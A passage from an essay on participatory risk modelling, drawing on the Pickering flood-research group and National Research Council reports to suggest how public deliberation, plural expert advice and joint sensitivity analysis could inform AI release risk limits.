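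This is a much larger role than ordinary participatory modelling gives people. Landström and colleagues contrast it with a river project in Portugal, where 17 to 57 representatives of local interests attended each of three workshops. The representatives helped define the problem and discussed the results, but the researchers wrote the equations and chose the values between meetings.

### What happened in Pickering afterwards

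The government later paid for a trial scheme that included upstream storage. The University of Oxford's *Engaging communities in flood risk science and management* quotes an Environment Agency manager who called the research "very much a catalyst" for the successful bid. The university wrote this account to show the impact of its research, so it had a reason to emphasise the group's role, but the manager's comment is specific and he worked for the agency the residents had distrusted.

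Forest Research's *Slowing the Flow at Pickering* estimates that, during heavy rain on Boxing Day 2015, the scheme cut the flood peak by 15–20% and kept water out of a few homes and a museum. This result doesn't cleanly test the group's model, because the partnership that ran the scheme made the estimate and built much more than a few bunds. *Slowing the flow scheme helped avoid Christmas flooding* lists a flood storage reservoir, 40,000 trees and more than 300 leaky dams. BBC News' *Pickering leaky dams flood prevention scheme 'a success'* also reports the Environment Agency's warning that the scheme would not work in extreme rainfall.

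There was no comparison group of scientists working on the same problem without residents, so nobody knows what the scientists would have found alone. They were already interested in upstream measures before they met anyone from Pickering. The most convincing evidence that participation made a difference is the change of model, because the researchers documented why they set their own program aside.

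AI companies could copy only part of this approach. A flood model is safe to share with anyone, but tiered disclosure would keep most people from seeing the details of a biological attack. Residents also had decades of experience with floods, while nobody has experience of an AI-enabled catastrophe. The approach is better suited to familiar harms such as fraud or hospital ransomware, where victims and technicians know things that AI specialists don't.

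### Alternating analysis and deliberation

The US National Research Council proposed a general version of this in *Understanding Risk* (1996), which describes two activities. Analysis uses systematic methods, such as measurement and modelling, to answer factual questions. In deliberation, people with different knowledge and interests discuss which questions to ask and what the answers mean, without having to reach a consensus.

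The Council mainly argued that analysis and discussion should alternate. For example, hospital managers might begin by telling modellers that cancelled operations worry them more than ransoms. The modellers then calculate how many operations a ransomware attack would delay, and find that the number depends mostly on how quickly a hospital restores its computers. The managers point out that small hospitals have no staff to do this at weekends, so the modellers run the calculation again. If the experts had finished the analysis before anyone else commented, as they usually do, the weekend problem would probably have come up too late to change it.

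In 2008 the National Academies published a second Council report on public participation, this one about environmental decisions. It concluded that well-run participation improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions and makes people better able to take part in future. It also found that these benefits usually go together, so agencies don't generally have to give up quality to gain legitimacy. Participation done badly can make matters worse. How an agency ran the process seemed to matter more than whether it chose a format such as a citizen jury or an advisory committee.

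This is the broadest evidence available, but most of it comes from case studies, including a well-known collection of 239 that researchers scored from published accounts. Agencies didn't choose at random which decisions to open to the public, and people may be more willing to write up successes. "When done well" is also a little circular if observers judge a process partly by its outcome. Beierle (1998), in *Public Participation in Environmental Decisions*, proposed judging participation against a fixed set of social goals, which reduces this problem.

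### Showing assumptions and disagreement

People can deliberate about a calculation only if they can see where it might be wrong. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, objected to experts giving decision-makers a single definitive answer. He wanted "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several reasonable answers and the assumptions behind each. In the ransomware case, the experts would tell the board that the release stays within the company's limit if fewer than 5.625% of attacks succeed, and that one of the two experts expects a higher success rate. An executive could still pick the answer that suits the launch date, but directors would know that the experts had also given another answer.

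*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Andrea Saltelli and 21 co-authors, 2020) responds partly to how governments were using Covid-19 models. It asks modellers to test their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, explain how their interests and purposes shaped the model, consider how a number might mislead, and admit what they don't know.

The advice on assumptions is the easiest to apply. Modellers often vary one input at a time, which can make a result look more certain than it is. For example, if the ransomware modellers think each group will make 6 to 10 attempts and 4.5% to 6% will succeed, varying only the number of attempts leaves out the uncertainty about the success rate.

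| What the modellers vary | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Success rate only, with 8 attempts | $3.2 million to $5.6 million |
| Attempts only, with a 5.25% success rate | $2.3 million to $6.5 million |
| Both together | $1.4 million to $8.0 million |

The company's $5 million limit falls within all three ranges, but the release could exceed it by $0.6 million in the first row, $1.5 million in the second and $3 million in the third. Anyone who can read the table can ask why a company published only the first row.

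### Cost, delay and unequal influence

Participation costs money, but not always more than the alternative. The Ryedale group calculated that its research cost less than £110,000, and cited press reports that earlier work on flood options around Pickering had cost more than £750,000. The comparison favours the group, because a research project doesn't have to produce a scheme that engineers can build.

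Delay is a more serious problem for AI releases. The Ryedale group worked for about a year, while OpenAI launched two versions of Astra within eleven weeks. No group that slow could review each launch, but it could work between launches on the parts of a risk model that change slowly, such as which harms to count.

Organised interests are also likely to dominate an open process. An AI company gains a great deal from a lenient risk limit and can send paid staff to every meeting, while each member of the public gains little by attending. The Ryedale team tried to avoid this by inviting people as individuals rather than as representatives of organisations. But the residents were volunteers, and people with evening jobs or young children may not have volunteered. A company or regulator could instead choose people at random and pay them, as organisers of citizen juries often do.

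Skill is harder to equalise. In Ryedale, residents hesitated at first to offer what they knew. A coordinator visited each of them between meetings to ask what they thought of the last one, and sent paper copies of the online discussion to people who couldn't use the website. The group also held an extra session to work through two official flood reports. Without help like this, an invitation to comment on a risk model will mostly attract people who already know how to read one.
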